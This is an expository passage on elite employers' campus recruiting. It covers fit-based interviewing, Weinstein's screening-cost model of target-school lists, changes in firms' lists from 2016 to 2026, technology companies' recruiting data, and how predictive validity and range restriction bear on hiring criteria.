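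But the evaluators mostly claimed that similar colleagues made work more enjoyable, not that they made anyone more productive. Rivera cites mixed research on how similarity affects a team's work. Similar people trust each other and communicate more easily, but they can also pay less attention to the task and make worse decisions. Rivera's study cannot show which effect is larger at these firms.

The interviewer's interests also differ from the firm's. He may soon share an office with the new hire, so he gets much of the benefit if she is pleasant to be around, while the firm bears most of the harm if she is less able than the person it turned down. Rivera points to another possible mismatch, in that the firms choose people who have devoted years to a sport or hobby and then give them a job that leaves little time for one.

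When Rivera asked evaluators why fit was part of official policy, they most often cited retention. Replacing trained people is expensive, and a banking director said the aim was to find people who would fit in "so that once they get here, they will not leave." Yet turnover is high. Many who leave by choice want more time outside work, more interesting problems or, if they join a hedge fund, more money, and hiring people with similar hobbies provides none of these. Turnover might be even higher if firms ignored fit. Testing this would require comparing how long employees with high and low fit ratings stayed, and Rivera had no such data.

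The closest evidence comes from Shukla, who traced the later careers of nearly all the students who found jobs through the college. First jobs lasted about two years on average, and graduates from disadvantaged castes stayed in theirs about 15 percent longer than comparable colleagues. About 68 percent of all the graduates were promoted, and those from disadvantaged castes were about 10 percentage points more likely to be promoted than comparable colleagues. The estimate for the most selective tenth of jobs was similar, but too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no difference.

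Indian managers had defended questions about family background partly as a way to predict who would leave, but the group that fared worst in these interviews stayed longest. Shukla notes that these employees may have stayed because they had fewer other offers. That would make tenure a weaker measure of how good they were at the job, but it would matter much less to an employer worried about turnover.

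Interviewers may have learned something useful even though the disadvantaged candidates they hired stayed longer. If they held these candidates to a higher standard, the few who met it should have been unusually good, which would explain why they stayed longer and rose faster. Shukla also had no interview scores to compare with later performance. His results are therefore stronger evidence against applying a higher standard to one group than against interviewing for fit.

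## Screening costs and the length of the list

Interviews use up billable time, so a short list of schools can make sense even if elite graduates are no better at the job than able people from elsewhere. If interviews cost nothing, an employer could meet all its applicants and would have little reason to care where they had studied.

### The cost of finding one able applicant

Weinstein offers the strongest economic case for short lists, in a model where students are either able or not, and a firm with one job to fill chooses one university to recruit at. The firm's screening cost depends on three numbers:

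- p, the share of students at the university who are able
- z, the average number of students who apply to each firm there
- c, the cost of assessing one applicant, from reading the résumé to holding the interview

The firm assesses its applicants one at a time in random order and stops when it hires the first able one. The number of applicants varies randomly around an average of z, following a Poisson distribution. On average, pz applicants are able. The chance that none is able is e^(−pz), so the firm fills the job with probability 1 − e^(−pz).

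Each assessment has a probability p of producing the hire, so the chance of filling the job equals p times the expected number of assessments. Dividing that chance by p gives the expected number of assessments, and multiplying by c gives the expected screening cost:

c(1 − e^(−pz)) / p

The table works this out for two universities where a firm can expect ten applicants.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
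| Able applicants, on average | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of filling the job | 99% | 63% |
| Expected screening cost | 2.0c | 6.3c |
| Screening cost per hire | 2c | 10c |

The cost per hire is the expected cost divided by the chance of hiring, which is c/p for any z. If a firm persuades more students to apply at the second university, it is more likely to fill the job, but each hire still costs 10c.

When assessing students is costly, firms care about the share of able students as well as the number. Suppose a state university has 3,000 interested students, 300 of them able, while a small college has 400, 200 of them able. If assessment were free, the state university would attract 1.5 times as many firms as the college, because only the number of able students would matter. The more assessment costs, the more firms move to the college, even though it has fewer able students.

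### Why firms don't all crowd onto the same campuses

Screening costs less at the most selective universities, but hiring there costs more because firms compete for the same students, which pushes up wages and leaves some jobs empty. At a less selective university, a firm gets a larger number of able applicants for each job and can pay them less. In Weinstein's model, firms spread out until a job is equally profitable at every university where any firm recruits.

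Weinstein estimated the model separately for four regions of the United States, counting students as able if they scored at least 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section or 30 out of 36 on the ACT. In the East, assessing one applicant cost an estimated 9 percent of what an able hire was worth to the firm. If, over about five years, an able hire is worth $50,000 more than that person would produce in another industry, each assessment costs $4,500. The next table applies the formula to Weinstein's estimates for two eastern universities.

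| | MIT | Fordham |
|---|---|---|
| Share of able students | 86% | 14% |
| Able applicants per job | 1.25 | 4.2 |
| Chance of filling the job | 71% | 99% |
| Screening cost per hire | $5,200 | $32,000 |
| Pay above what the student could earn elsewhere | $22,500 | $1,000 |
| Expected profit per job | $16,000 | $16,000 |

Weinstein estimates a cost of $14,500 per hire at Fordham, but that calculation seems to include only able applicants where the formula should include all applicants. With all applicants included, a firm recruiting at Fordham assesses about seven people to find one able applicant, and the cost per hire more than doubles.

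Some universities attract no firms. A firm that recruits alone at a university has no competitors to outbid, so it earns the value of an able hire minus c/p. At the University of New Hampshire, where about 5 percent of students count as able, c/p is $90,000, far more than the hire is worth. In the East, the estimated cutoff is about 14 percent able students, and 85 of the region's 168 universities fall below it. Finding able students at these universities costs too much, even though they would be just as productive as MIT's.

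A real firm may find it hard to take advantage of the lower wages at less selective universities. Rivera found that starting salaries within a firm did not vary by university, so a firm with one pay scale would pay a Fordham graduate as much as an MIT graduate. It would still benefit from less competition at Fordham, but would have less reason to recruit there than the model implies. Firms with lower pay scales have more reason to recruit there.

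### Texas A&M and Penn State

Weinstein tested the model on the lists described earlier from 39 finance and consulting firms. The test uses the fact that firms recruit at a university mostly for nearby offices. If assessment is costly, a firm should start with the universities in its region that have the highest share of able students and work down. A university surrounded by more selective ones should then attract fewer firms than an equally selective university with less selective neighbors.

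Texas A&M and Penn State are similar in size, and about 17 percent of students at each have top mathematics scores. But Texas A&M ranks 28th in its region by that measure, while Penn State ranks 70th in the crowded East. Bain's website showed that the firm actively recruited at Texas A&M but not at Penn State.

The other firms followed the same pattern. Among universities a quarter of the way up the selectivity ranking, consulting firms were 3 percentage points less likely to recruit at one that ranked 64 places lower in its region. That is a large difference, since the average chance that a given firm recruited at a given university was 6.2 percent. In the 2018 revision, Weinstein reports that at universities of median selectivity, a better regional rank doubled the chance of attracting a consulting firm and raised graduates' wages by 4 percent.

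Weinstein's data also count against some other explanations. Regional rank mattered even after Weinstein accounted for the number of able students at each university, so firms were probably not choosing universities mainly to spread the fixed cost of a campus visit. Rank also mattered among firms that send consultants to clients far from their home office, which counts against the explanation that local clients prefer graduates of locally prestigious universities. Employees' loyalty to their old universities is harder to rule out. Weinstein accepts that such loyalty could keep a list going, but argues that screening costs explain how the list began. The results were less certain when Weinstein used the government's definitions of regions.

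Firms' choice of universities depends on distance as well as selectivity. *Employer Geography, Campus Recruiting, and Post-Graduation Outcomes* (Weinstein, 2019) followed more than 70 finance and consulting firms from 2000 to 2013. A firm was nearly twice as likely to recruit at a university after it opened an office nearby, and the effect was strongest within 10 miles. Students 15 miles away would be almost as willing to take the job, so the most likely explanation is the travel time of the employees who do the recruiting. Some firms even passed over a more selective university for a closer one. A firm's list of target schools therefore partly reflects how easily its employees can get to them.

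### What the cost estimate includes

Weinstein did not measure interviewers' time directly, but inferred the $4,500 figure from how strongly firms prefer universities with a high share of able students over those with the same number in a larger student body. Anything else that draws firms to selective universities, such as snobbery or clients who like a famous name, could therefore inflate the estimate. The estimates also vary by region, from 3 percent of a hire's value in the Midwest to 12 percent in the West, and the Midwestern figure more than doubles under a different assumption about the number of jobs.

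A cost of $4,500 is plausible for someone who gets several interviews. Weinstein cites a government contract under which McKinsey charged about $164,000 a week for four consultants and some senior advice, or roughly $700 an hour. At that rate, $4,500 pays for about six and a half hours. But $4,500 is far too high for the average applicant, whose résumé gets a few minutes at most. Weinstein acknowledges that real firms reject many people quickly, and says the model best describes how they treat the rest.

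The model also assumes that all able students are equally productive, wherever they studied. This strengthens the argument for short lists, because the argument doesn't depend on elite graduates doing better work, but it also means that the model provides no evidence that they do. In the model, a firm that recruits only at MIT saves money on screening and gets the same quality of hire it would have found at Fordham with more effort. If elite graduates were better workers, firms would have a further reason to keep the list short. If they left sooner, firms would have a reason to lengthen it, because a hire who stays twice as long justifies spending twice as much on screening.

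Weinstein used the model to simulate free screening in the East, where firms had an estimated 2,800 jobs to fill. The number of jobs firms recruited for rose from 0 to 3 at New Hampshire and from 6 to 14 at Fordham, and fell from 72 to 51 at MIT. Expected profit per job rose from $16,000 to $26,500, again assuming an able hire is worth $50,000. Free screening is unrealistic, but the 2018 version estimates that halving the cost of screening would raise the share of hires from outside the most selective quarter of universities by 27 percent.

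A firm can get much of this benefit by giving a cheap first test and fully assessing only those who pass. Suppose the test from the earlier example of qualified applicants, which 90 percent of able people and 20 percent of others pass, costs almost nothing to give. If one applicant in ten is able, one in three of those who pass will be, so each hire takes three full assessments on average instead of ten.

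| Cheap first test | Cost per hire, p = 0.5 | Cost per hire, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0c | 10.0c |
| 20% of unable applicants pass | 1.2c | 3.0c |
| 80% of unable applicants pass | 1.9c | 9.0c |

A good test cuts the penalty for recruiting at the less selective university from 8c per hire to less than 2c, while a poor test leaves almost all of it in place. The best length for the list therefore depends heavily on whether the employer has a cheap test that works.

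### Employers that choose after others

*Recruiting Talent* (Board, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Sadzik, 2026) drops Weinstein's assumption that all firms are equally good at assessing people. In its model, every able worker passes a firm's test, but firms differ in the share of unable workers they reject. Workers take the best-paid job they can get, so the highest-paying firm chooses from everyone and each lower-paying firm chooses from those who remain. If q is the share of able people in a firm's pool and s is the share of unable people its test rejects, the share of able people among its hires is q / (1 − s(1 − q)).

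Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers are able, and that the highest-paying firms hire 100 people using a test that rejects 80 percent of the unable. About 32 of their hires will be able, leaving 68 able people among the other 900. If another firm then hires from this group using a test that rejects only half of the unable, about 14 percent of its recruits will be able, compared with 18 percent if it had hired first.

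Board and his coauthors show that the firms that screen best pay the most and choose first, as long as talent is scarce. Scarce here means that even someone who passes the hardest test is more likely to lack ability than to have it. A good test is worth most in a pool that still contains a fair number of able people, so firms with good tests are willing to pay to choose first. The result also holds when each assessment costs money. If able employees are better at recognizing ability in others, the leading firms keep their advantage indefinitely.

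This is good for the leading firms but bad for the industry, which would employ more able people if the weakest screeners chose first. In one example, 9 percent of firms can screen and 90 percent cannot. If the firms that can screen choose last, the industry does as well as it would if 90 percent could screen, 9 percent could not, and the good screeners chose first. Firms also spend more on screening than is good for the industry, because part of each firm's gain comes at the expense of firms that choose later.

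Together, the two models suggest that an employer should be careful about copying another's list. A bank that pays top salaries might find that half its applicants at an elite university are able, which makes its cost per hire 2c. An employer that pays less would see the students who remain after the bank has hired. If only a fifth of them are able, its cost per hire is 5c, and it might do better at a university the bank never visits. However, Board and his coauthors assume in their model that workers care only about pay, so this warning does not apply to able students who would turn down the bank for work they like better.

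### Longer lists, 2016 to 2023

Over the past decade, some firms found cheaper ways to assess students, so under Weinstein's model their lists should have grown. Weinstein pointed to Goldman's 2016 switch to recorded video interviews as an early example. Goldman already recruited at 400 schools worldwide, but more than half of its undergraduate hires came from fewer than 50 of them, according to Human Resources Online's *Goldman Sachs ditches on-campus interviews for Ivy League schools*.

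Goldman Sachs' *Changes in Campus Recruiting* also announced standardized questions and said that recruiters would keep visiting campuses. Employees still had to watch and score the videos, as Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs is changing an age-old Wall Street hiring practice* reported, and MBA students still met their interviewers in person. The change therefore saved travel and scheduling more than evaluation time. Vicki Tung, Goldman Sachs' head of campus recruiting, said that video meant the firm was no longer limited to schools its staff could travel to.

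The bank also had a reason that Weinstein's model leaves out. Russell Horwitz, a Goldman executive, said that students from schools like Harvard and Yale might be less likely to stay, with many leaving after two years. PeopleFluent (2020), a company that sells recruiting software, reports that Goldman interviewed students from 798 schools in 2015, and apparently from 1,268 a few years later. These figures count schools where at least one student got an interview, so they do not show whether the 50 or so target schools still supply most of the hires.

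McKinsey went further, at least in its stated aims. In *Why McKinsey is pivoting from pedigree to potential* (Burton and Confino, 2023), Katy George, then its chief people officer, said the firm had increased the number of schools it drew on from about 700 to about 1,500 and wanted to reach 5,000. Its cheap first test was a video game called Solve, which measures problem-solving without requiring business vocabulary or weeks of practice with classmates. More than 150,000 candidates had played it in two years. George had no figures yet on how many of them McKinsey had hired.

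### Shorter lists again

By January 2026, McKinsey was holding in-person events at a shortlist of 20 universities and had deleted the line "We hire people, not degrees" from its careers page. The line was still there in mid-2024, according to NAICU's *Don't Say 'Elite'* (2024). *'Employers are increasingly turning to degree and GPA' in hiring* (Angelo, 2026) quotes a McKinsey recruiting partner who called the change "recommitting to a high-touch process." GE Appliances used to make repeated visits to 45 to 50 schools a year and now visits 15.

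McKinsey's figure of 1,500 counts schools that supplied candidates, and its figure of 20 counts schools where it holds events, so the firm did not necessarily cut its list from 1,500 schools to 20. It may well still accept applications from the other 1,480, as it did from non-target schools before 2016. But it has clearly changed where its employees spend their time.

The best evidence of a wider trend is still the rise in the share of companies that recruit only from a short list of schools, from 17 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2025. The figures come from Veris Insights, a recruiting research firm, which surveyed just over 150 companies in 2025. If its 2022 survey was about the same size, the increase is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Most of the other companies also focused on target schools but accepted applications from elsewhere.

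### Why the lists shrank

Recruiters often blame AI-written applications. Ellis (2026) reports in *Elite Colleges Are Back at the Top of the List* that companies receive floods of identical-looking résumés written with ChatGPT, and that some use a candidate's university to tell them apart. If a chatbot lets most unable applicants produce a convincing application, reading applications no longer filters them out, and the firm again relies on expensive interviews and the university's name, as in the bottom row of the cheap-test table. AI also makes it easy for each person to apply to more firms.

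There is less evidence for this explanation than its popularity suggests. Goldman already had 313,000 applicants for all its jobs and internships in 2015, years before ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2016). In 2023 it had slightly more than 300,000 for entry-level jobs alone and hired about 2,500 of them, according to Fortune (2024). These figures count different things, so they can't show how much applications grew. The complaints about identical résumés come from recruiters' impressions, and nobody has measured how much less employers can now learn from a written application. AI could also make lists longer, if firms use it to assess people more cheaply.

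The job market weakened over the same years. NACE (2025), the trade association for campus recruiters, found that 50.5 percent of employers planned to increase graduate hiring in the fall of 2022, compared with 27 percent in the fall of 2024. In Weinstein's model, a weaker job market would shorten lists even if the cost of assessment stayed the same. When firms have fewer jobs to fill, they compete less for students at the most selective universities, so recruiting there becomes more profitable and fewer other universities are worth visiting. If expected profit per job rose from $16,000 to $25,000, the cutoff for a university in the East would rise from a share of about 13 or 14 percent to 18 percent.

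Forsythe and Weinstein confirm in *Recruiting Intensity, Hires, and Vacancies* that employers of new graduates adjust their recruiting effort and hiring standards with the business cycle. But a weak market can't be the whole explanation, because researchers quoted by Angelo compare today's recruiting to that of 2018 and 2019, when the job market was strong and firms also prioritized meeting students in person.

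Ellis also reports from the same research that diversity was a priority in choosing schools for nearly 60 percent of employers in 2022 but only 31 percent in 2025. That change is about three times as large as the increase in short lists. It suggests that some firms kept long lists in 2022 because they valued a wider mix of applicants enough to pay for more screening, not because screening had become cheap. However, some employers may have kept their diversity goals and only stopped describing them that way. In a 2025 survey reported by Gray in *The Top Strategies Employers Use to Ensure a Robust Candidate Pool*, recruiting at schools that serve particular demographic groups was still among the most common strategies.

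The return to offices gives firms a reason to recruit at nearby universities of any rank, but not at elite ones across the country. Bill, a financial technology company, now concentrates on colleges near its offices in California and Utah, which fits Weinstein's findings about distance. The return to meeting candidates in person could matter more. A face-to-face conversation is harder to fake with a chatbot, and according to Ellis, employers increasingly want to judge curiosity and the ability to "read a room" as AI takes over tasks such as making slides. But these meetings require staff time and travel that video had saved, so a firm that relies on them has to visit fewer places.

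Of these explanations, the weaker job market and the retreat from diversity goals have the best data. The mechanism for AI-written applications is clear, but there is little data on it. All of them changed between 2022 and 2025, so comparing those two years cannot separate their effects. Habit also plays a part. By far the most common strategy in Gray's survey was to return to schools where the employer already had relationships and had hired successfully. An employer that chooses schools this way will not reconsider its list each time screening costs change.

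Britain offers a partial comparison. Graduate hiring there fell 8 percent in a year, according to Tyler (2025), and British employers also face AI-written applications. Yet according to Prospects Luminate, the share of employers with no minimum entry requirements, which had earlier risen from 11 to 23 percent, has barely changed since 2022–23. Entry requirements are not the same as lists of universities, but if AI and a weak market were enough to make employers rely on credentials again, that share should have fallen at least slightly.

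News from late 2026 is mixed. In *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) reports that generative AI has made the market for some graduates, especially in computer science, as tough as in a major recession. In *Employers Say AI Will Make College Degrees More Important*, Palmer (2026) reports that 48 percent of employers expect AI to make degrees more important, though this concerns having a degree at all, not which school it comes from. In Britain, ISE (2026), an association of student employers, finds that graduate jobs have stabilized but record applications and misuse of AI are disrupting recruitment. If American hiring also recovers and lists stay short, the weak market will look like a less important cause of their length.

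## Recruiting by large technology companies

Large technology companies have a cheap first test that most banks and consultancies lack. An applicant for a programming job can write a short program, and software can check whether it works. If screening costs explain why employers recruit from short lists of universities, these companies should be able to look well beyond a few famous ones. They do to some extent, but they have also courted favored campuses, ranked universities and looked for people who fit in.

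### Campus fairs and coding tests

On a favored campus, technology recruiting looks much like consulting recruiting. *Career Funneling* (Binder, Davis and Bloom, 2016) draws on interviews conducted in 2013 and 2014 with students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford. One Stanford student, who had just accepted a job at a social media company, said companies held about ten information sessions a week in the fall. Companies could hold these sessions and attend the career fair by paying a group run by the computer science department, and some paid tens of thousands of dollars a year.

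*This might be why there are few Black engineers in Big Tech* (Tiku, 2021) reports that Google's recruiting department ranked universities and used the ranking to set budgets and priorities. The department classed Stanford and MIT as "elite" and large engineering schools such as Georgia Tech as "tier 1" or "tier 2." It called historically Black colleges "long tail" schools, reasoning that they might take a long time to produce many graduates qualified for Google. Google agreed to drop the ranking in 2020, after about a dozen Black recruiters argued that it perpetuated racial bias.

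The ranking may have been partly self-fulfilling. According to an internal document from 2013, Google had never hired a computer science graduate of a historically Black college as an entry-level software engineer. Google then sent an engineer to teach an introductory class at Howard University, and 10 of the 60 students won internships. In 2019 it hired interns and full-time staff from 19 such colleges. These figures can't show how many qualified graduates Google had missed before, because it had changed the teaching as well as its recruiting. April Christina Curley, who led this outreach, told Tiku that résumé screeners had rejected her students because they didn't recognize the university's name. Curley says Google fired her for raising such concerns, which Google disputes.

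Technology companies differ from banks and law firms mainly in asking applicants to do something close to the work. In a typical first interview, the candidate writes code in a shared editor while an engineer watches. Rehearsal helps, as it does with case interviews, and Curley pointed out that Stanford had offered formal classes on technical interviews. She ran preparation sessions for students at historically Black colleges, but says Google came to see the sessions as an unfair advantage and told her to stop.

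People without the help of a campus recruiting team also have more ways to get hired. By 2007 Google had more than 100,000 applicants a month and was asking them to complete a survey that an algorithm scored from 0 to 100, according to Infopackets' *You're Hired! ... According to Google's Algorithm*. Google also ran Code Jam, a programming contest open to anyone. The 2012 winner, from Poland, beat 35,000 competitors for $10,000 and a likely job offer. An instructor at Dillard, a historically Black university in New Orleans, told Tiku that Google made offers to some of the school's graduates after they had worked at other technology companies, though it hired none straight after graduation.

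### Where the staff studied

College Transitions' *Top Feeders to Tech and Silicon Valley*, updated in 2025, used LinkedIn profiles to find the colleges of nearly 30,000 entry-level engineering and information technology staff at 15 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Berkeley came first with 1,041 of these staff, followed by Illinois with 598 and Michigan with 561. Harvard came 24th, with 169. Rivera's screeners did not consider Berkeley or Michigan prestigious.

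The top 30 universities account for about 9,600 people, or a third of the total. Angelo reports that most companies, across industries, now recruit from about 30 colleges. A technology company that hired only from the top 30 would miss two-thirds of the people who hold such jobs, though some of those people may have studied abroad.

Eleven of the twelve Ivy-Plus colleges still supply nearly 9 percent of these employees, more than ten times their share of American college students. Harvey Mudd, Caltech, Carnegie Mellon and MIT, all known for science and engineering, supply the most relative to their enrollment. The pattern could reflect who studies computing and who applies as much as whom the companies prefer.

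Resume Genius, which sells résumé software, used LinkedIn data from November 2025 to estimate what share of each college's alumni had ever worked at particular companies. The analysis covered only the top 50 colleges in a Forbes ranking.

| Company | Highest share of alumni | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Carnegie Mellon, 2.6% | Caltech, 1.3% | Stanford, 1.2% |
| Microsoft | University of Washington, 1.4% | Carnegie Mellon, 1.0% | Georgia Tech, 0.9% |
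| Meta | Carnegie Mellon, 1.4% | Georgia Tech, 0.6% | Caltech, 0.5% |
| Apple | Carnegie Mellon, 1.2% | Caltech, 0.7% | Stanford, 0.7% |

Carnegie Mellon ranked 43rd on the Forbes list and the University of Washington 50th, so technical strength and location seem to matter more in technology recruiting than general prestige. Washington's lead at Microsoft, which is headquartered nearby, fits Weinstein's finding that firms recruit close to their offices.

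The leading AI companies seem to draw on a narrower group of universities. Resume Genius counted 589 people from Stanford who had worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, 520 from Berkeley, 300 from MIT, 255 from Carnegie Mellon and 231 from Harvard. Those five universities made up more than half of the count, which left out every college below the top 50. OpenAI alone has more than 4,000 workers, according to Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, so the five probably supply well under half of the two companies' staff. A separate dataset on OpenAI, described in Briefly's *New ranking*, also has Stanford, Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon as the top four, in that order.

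Nearly half of OpenAI's hires over three years came from Google, Meta, Apple or Microsoft rather than straight from a campus, and about a quarter came from Google alone. OpenAI could see what these people had done at work, and another company had already paid to screen them for entry-level jobs. Some of the concentration of graduates from certain schools at OpenAI may therefore reflect choices that Google's recruiters made years earlier.

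### Google's findings on grades

In its early days, Google favored Ivy League candidates, mostly because this was efficient. According to Time's *Choosing candidates based on graduating colleges*, Laszlo Bock, then Google's head of human resources, came to think this was a serious mistake. He pointed to exceptional students at state universities who had fought to get there.

Google also tried to find out what its good employees had in common. In 2006 Todd Carlisle, an analyst with a doctorate in organizational psychology, wrote a 300-question survey for every employee (*The Science of Smart Hiring*, The Atlantic, 2016). It covered topics ranging from world records to pets, and Carlisle compared the answers with measures of job performance. By the time the survey for applicants followed, Bock believed that grades and interviews, which Google relied on most, often predicted performance poorly.

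In a 2013 *New York Times* interview quoted by IAALS, a legal research institute, Bock called grades and test scores "worthless" for hiring. He said there was "no correlation at all except for brand-new college grads," for whom it was slight. He also dismissed the brainteasers Google had been known for, according to The Register's *Google staffing boss* (2013). In 2015 he said that grades were somewhat predictive for the first two years of a career but not after that.

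Google did not publish the data behind these statements. Bock did not say how many employees the analyses covered, how Google measured their performance, or how large the correlations were. "Slight" and "somewhat predictive" could describe the same result or two different ones. He also did not report how graduates of different universities compared, so his findings on grades are not evidence about whether the university a person attended predicts performance.

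Chabris and Wai (2014), in *Hire like Google?*, accepted that Bock might be right about Google's staff but argued that other employers shouldn't copy the company. Most of Google's employees had attended selective universities, which had already chosen them partly for their grades and test scores, so range restriction would hide much of those measures' predictive power among all applicants. Bock's results are therefore weak evidence of how the people Google turned away would have performed.

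In 2015 Bock still listed cognitive ability among the four qualities Google wanted, along with leadership, intellectual humility and "Googleyness," its word for cultural fit. He said that knowing how to do the job mattered least, much as Rivera's evaluators had. Google says it stopped hiring for "culture fit" in 2017 and now looks for people who add to its culture. Its recruiters kept ranking universities for five years after Bock criticized the early preference for the Ivy League. The ranking is compatible with his criticism if it decided only where recruiters spent their time, but Curley's account suggests that school names also affected who got an interview.

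### A thousand anonymous interviews

Interviewing.io has published more direct data on school names. The site lets programmers practice technical interviews anonymously, and those who do well can get real interviews with employers. In *We looked at how a thousand college students performed in technical interviews*, Jordan compared about 1,000 of the site's users in their third or fourth year of college.

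Each student first took a coding test of about 15 minutes. Those who passed could book a practice interview with an engineer, typically from a company such as Google or Facebook. The engineer set a programming problem and scored the student's technical ability from 1 to 4, where 3 generally meant good enough to move forward. Jordan sorted universities into four tiers using the U.S. News rankings: an elite group that included MIT and Berkeley, the rest of the top 15, the rest of the top 50, and all others. Scores did not differ significantly by tier in either year of study.

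Jordan acknowledges that this result depends on the coding test but does not report pass rates by tier. Suppose that 60 of every 100 students at elite universities would pass, compared with 20 of every 100 in the bottom tier. Those who passed could be equally good, but an employer would have to test three times as many students in the bottom tier to find the same number. The test is cheap, though, so testing more students would cost little.

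The students also chose to use the service. The best students at top universities may feel no need to practice, while those who sign up from lesser-known ones may be unusually motivated, and either would make the measured gap between tiers smaller. Jordan acknowledges this but argues that almost everyone fears technical interviews. When the company first advertised, about 7,000 people signed up in a day, and roughly a quarter were senior engineers from companies like Google and Facebook. These sign-ups show wide demand for practice, but they don't show that the students who used the service were typical of their universities.

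A modest difference could also have gone undetected. If the students were spread evenly over four tiers and two years, each group had about 125 people. With a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a comparison of two such groups would miss a true gap of 0.2 points more than half the time.

Interviewing.io has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells employers an alternative to campus recruiting. But it has also published contrary evidence. Lerner's *Lessons from 3,000 technical interviews*, an earlier analysis of users with about five years' experience on average, found that people from top computer science schools scored higher. Attending a top school was less strongly linked to scores than having worked at a top company or taken online programming courses. People without a top school who had taken such courses outscored graduates of top schools.

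Lerner, a founder of the company, had publicly opposed hiring by pedigree and acknowledged that this finding went against her position. She suspected that top schools prepare students better for this kind of interview, which may not make them better engineers. Neither analysis included data on candidates after they were hired.

### How recruiting creates the wish for a job

Students at elite universities do not arrive wanting the jobs that companies recruit for there. Of the 56 people Binder and colleagues interviewed, only two had basic knowledge of finance when they started college, and none knew anything about consulting. The interviewees knew technology companies as users but had little idea what the jobs involved.

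That ignorance made students easy to influence. Each fall they watched older classmates compete for places at a few firms, and many joined in because they had always done well in competitions and feared missing out. They came to use offers to measure themselves against their peers, and an offer also promised security. Other jobs began to look ordinary. One Stanford graduate who cared deeply about education gave up on training as a teacher because she felt that "You can't just be a teacher after graduating from Stanford."

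Many students saw these jobs as temporary. In a survey of Harvard's class of 2014, about 31 percent of seniors were going into finance or consulting, but only 6 percent wanted to be in either field ten years later.

Pay is an obvious alternative explanation, but it can't be a complete one. *The Corporate Raid on Campus* (Marcus, 2025) cites a 2008 survey in which half of the Harvard students bound for finance or consulting said they would choose another career if money were not a concern. But in the 1950s and 1960s, graduates of elite universities went in large numbers to the State Department and the CIA, neither of which was known for high pay.

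Binder and her coauthors found many of their interviewees through student business clubs and studied no campus without heavy recruiting. Technology companies recruited more intensively at Stanford than at Harvard, and, as expected, a larger share of Stanford seniors entering work in 2014 went into technology (nearly a quarter, compared with about 15 percent at Harvard). But Stanford is also next to Silicon Valley and has long attracted engineers, so students' accounts of how their own plans changed are better evidence. The pattern has lasted. In Harvard's class of 2026, nearly a fifth of those entering work chose finance, 17 percent consulting and 15 percent technology, according to The Harvard Crimson.

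Recruiting can also put people off. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *How Tech Companies 'Alienate' Women In Recruiting*, two Stanford sociologists observed 84 technology recruiting sessions at a West Coast university in 2012 and 2013. They saw unequal roles for male and female presenters, references to geek culture and open gender stereotypes, which they thought could discourage women from applying.

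Students judged employers by where they recruited. A Harvard student told Binder's team that a mediocre firm was probably one that didn't come to Harvard, and that he was more skeptical of any firm that recruited at a state school. If many of his classmates agree, a firm that starts recruiting at more schools may become less attractive to students at the schools where it already recruits. Weinstein's model leaves out this drawback.

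## What shows that a hiring criterion predicts performance

Google's statements about grades and interviewing.io's comparison of universities both bear on whether something an employer can see before hiring a person predicts how well that person will work. Psychologists who study hiring usually measure this with a correlation, which takes some care to interpret because an employer sees only the work of the people it hired.

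### What a correlation is worth

The predictive validity of a hiring criterion is its correlation with later job performance. The table shows what different correlations mean if scores on the criterion and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Predictive validity | Chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is the better performer | Performance of the average hire, if the employer takes the top-scoring tenth |
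|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50th percentile of applicants |
| 0.1 | 53% | 57th percentile |
| 0.3 | 60% | 70th percentile |
| 0.5 | 67% | 81st percentile |

A criterion with a validity of 0.3 predicts any one person's performance poorly, since it ranks the worse of two applicants higher 40 percent of the time. It is more useful to an employer that can reject most applicants. If the employer hired the top-scoring half of its applicants instead of the top tenth, its average hire would be at only the 59th percentile. Elite firms can therefore benefit from criteria that would do little for an employer short of candidates.

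Incremental validity is how much a criterion improves prediction beyond the information an employer already uses. Suppose an interview has a validity of 0.42 and a second criterion has a validity of 0.20. If the two are unrelated, the best combination of them has a validity of 0.47. If they correlate at about 0.48, the best combination predicts no better than the interview alone. A university's name could therefore predict performance and still add nothing for an employer that already has a good test.

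### Range restriction

People who passed the same screen resemble each other on whatever the employer screened for. If a bank hires only people with grade averages above 3.5, its employees' grades barely differ, so grades will explain little of the difference in their work, even if people with averages of 2.5 would have done the job badly. This weakening of a correlation among people already selected is called range restriction.

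The standard correction assumes that an extra point on the criterion predicts the same improvement in performance at every level, and that other causes of good and bad work vary as much among applicants as among hires. Suppose the correlation among hires is 0.15, and their scores are half as spread out as the applicants' scores. The criterion then accounts for 0.15², or 2.25 percent, of the variance in the hires' performance, and other causes account for the remaining 97.75 percent. Applicants' scores are twice as spread out, so the criterion's contribution quadruples to 9, while the contribution of other causes stays at 97.75. The criterion's share among applicants is therefore 9/106.75, or 8.4 percent, and the square root of that gives a correlation of 0.29.

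In general, if r is the correlation among hires and U is the applicants' standard deviation on the criterion divided by the hires', the corrected correlation is:

rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

An employer would halve the spread by hiring roughly the top quarter of applicants on that criterion alone.

Range restriction also distorts comparisons between criteria. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, who may vary less in intelligence than in personality. Intelligence can then look unimportant to their careers just because they have similar levels of it. Similarly, a firm that screens hard on grades and then studies its own staff could conclude that polish matters more than ability. If it hires from only one university, it can't calculate the correlation between university and performance.

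### Unequal bars

Comparing hires can also mislead when an employer holds different groups to different standards. Suppose 100 people from listed schools and 100 from elsewhere apply to a firm, and the firm can correctly predict each applicant's performance on a 100-point scale.

| Performance if hired | Applicants from listed schools | Applicants from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 |
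| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Average | 65 | 54 |

The firm hires everyone from a listed school who would score at least 60, but hires people from elsewhere only if they would score 80. Its 80 hires from listed schools average 71, and its 10 hires from elsewhere average 80. Someone who looked only at the staff might conclude that people from elsewhere are generally better, although applicants from elsewhere average 11 points lower than applicants from listed schools.

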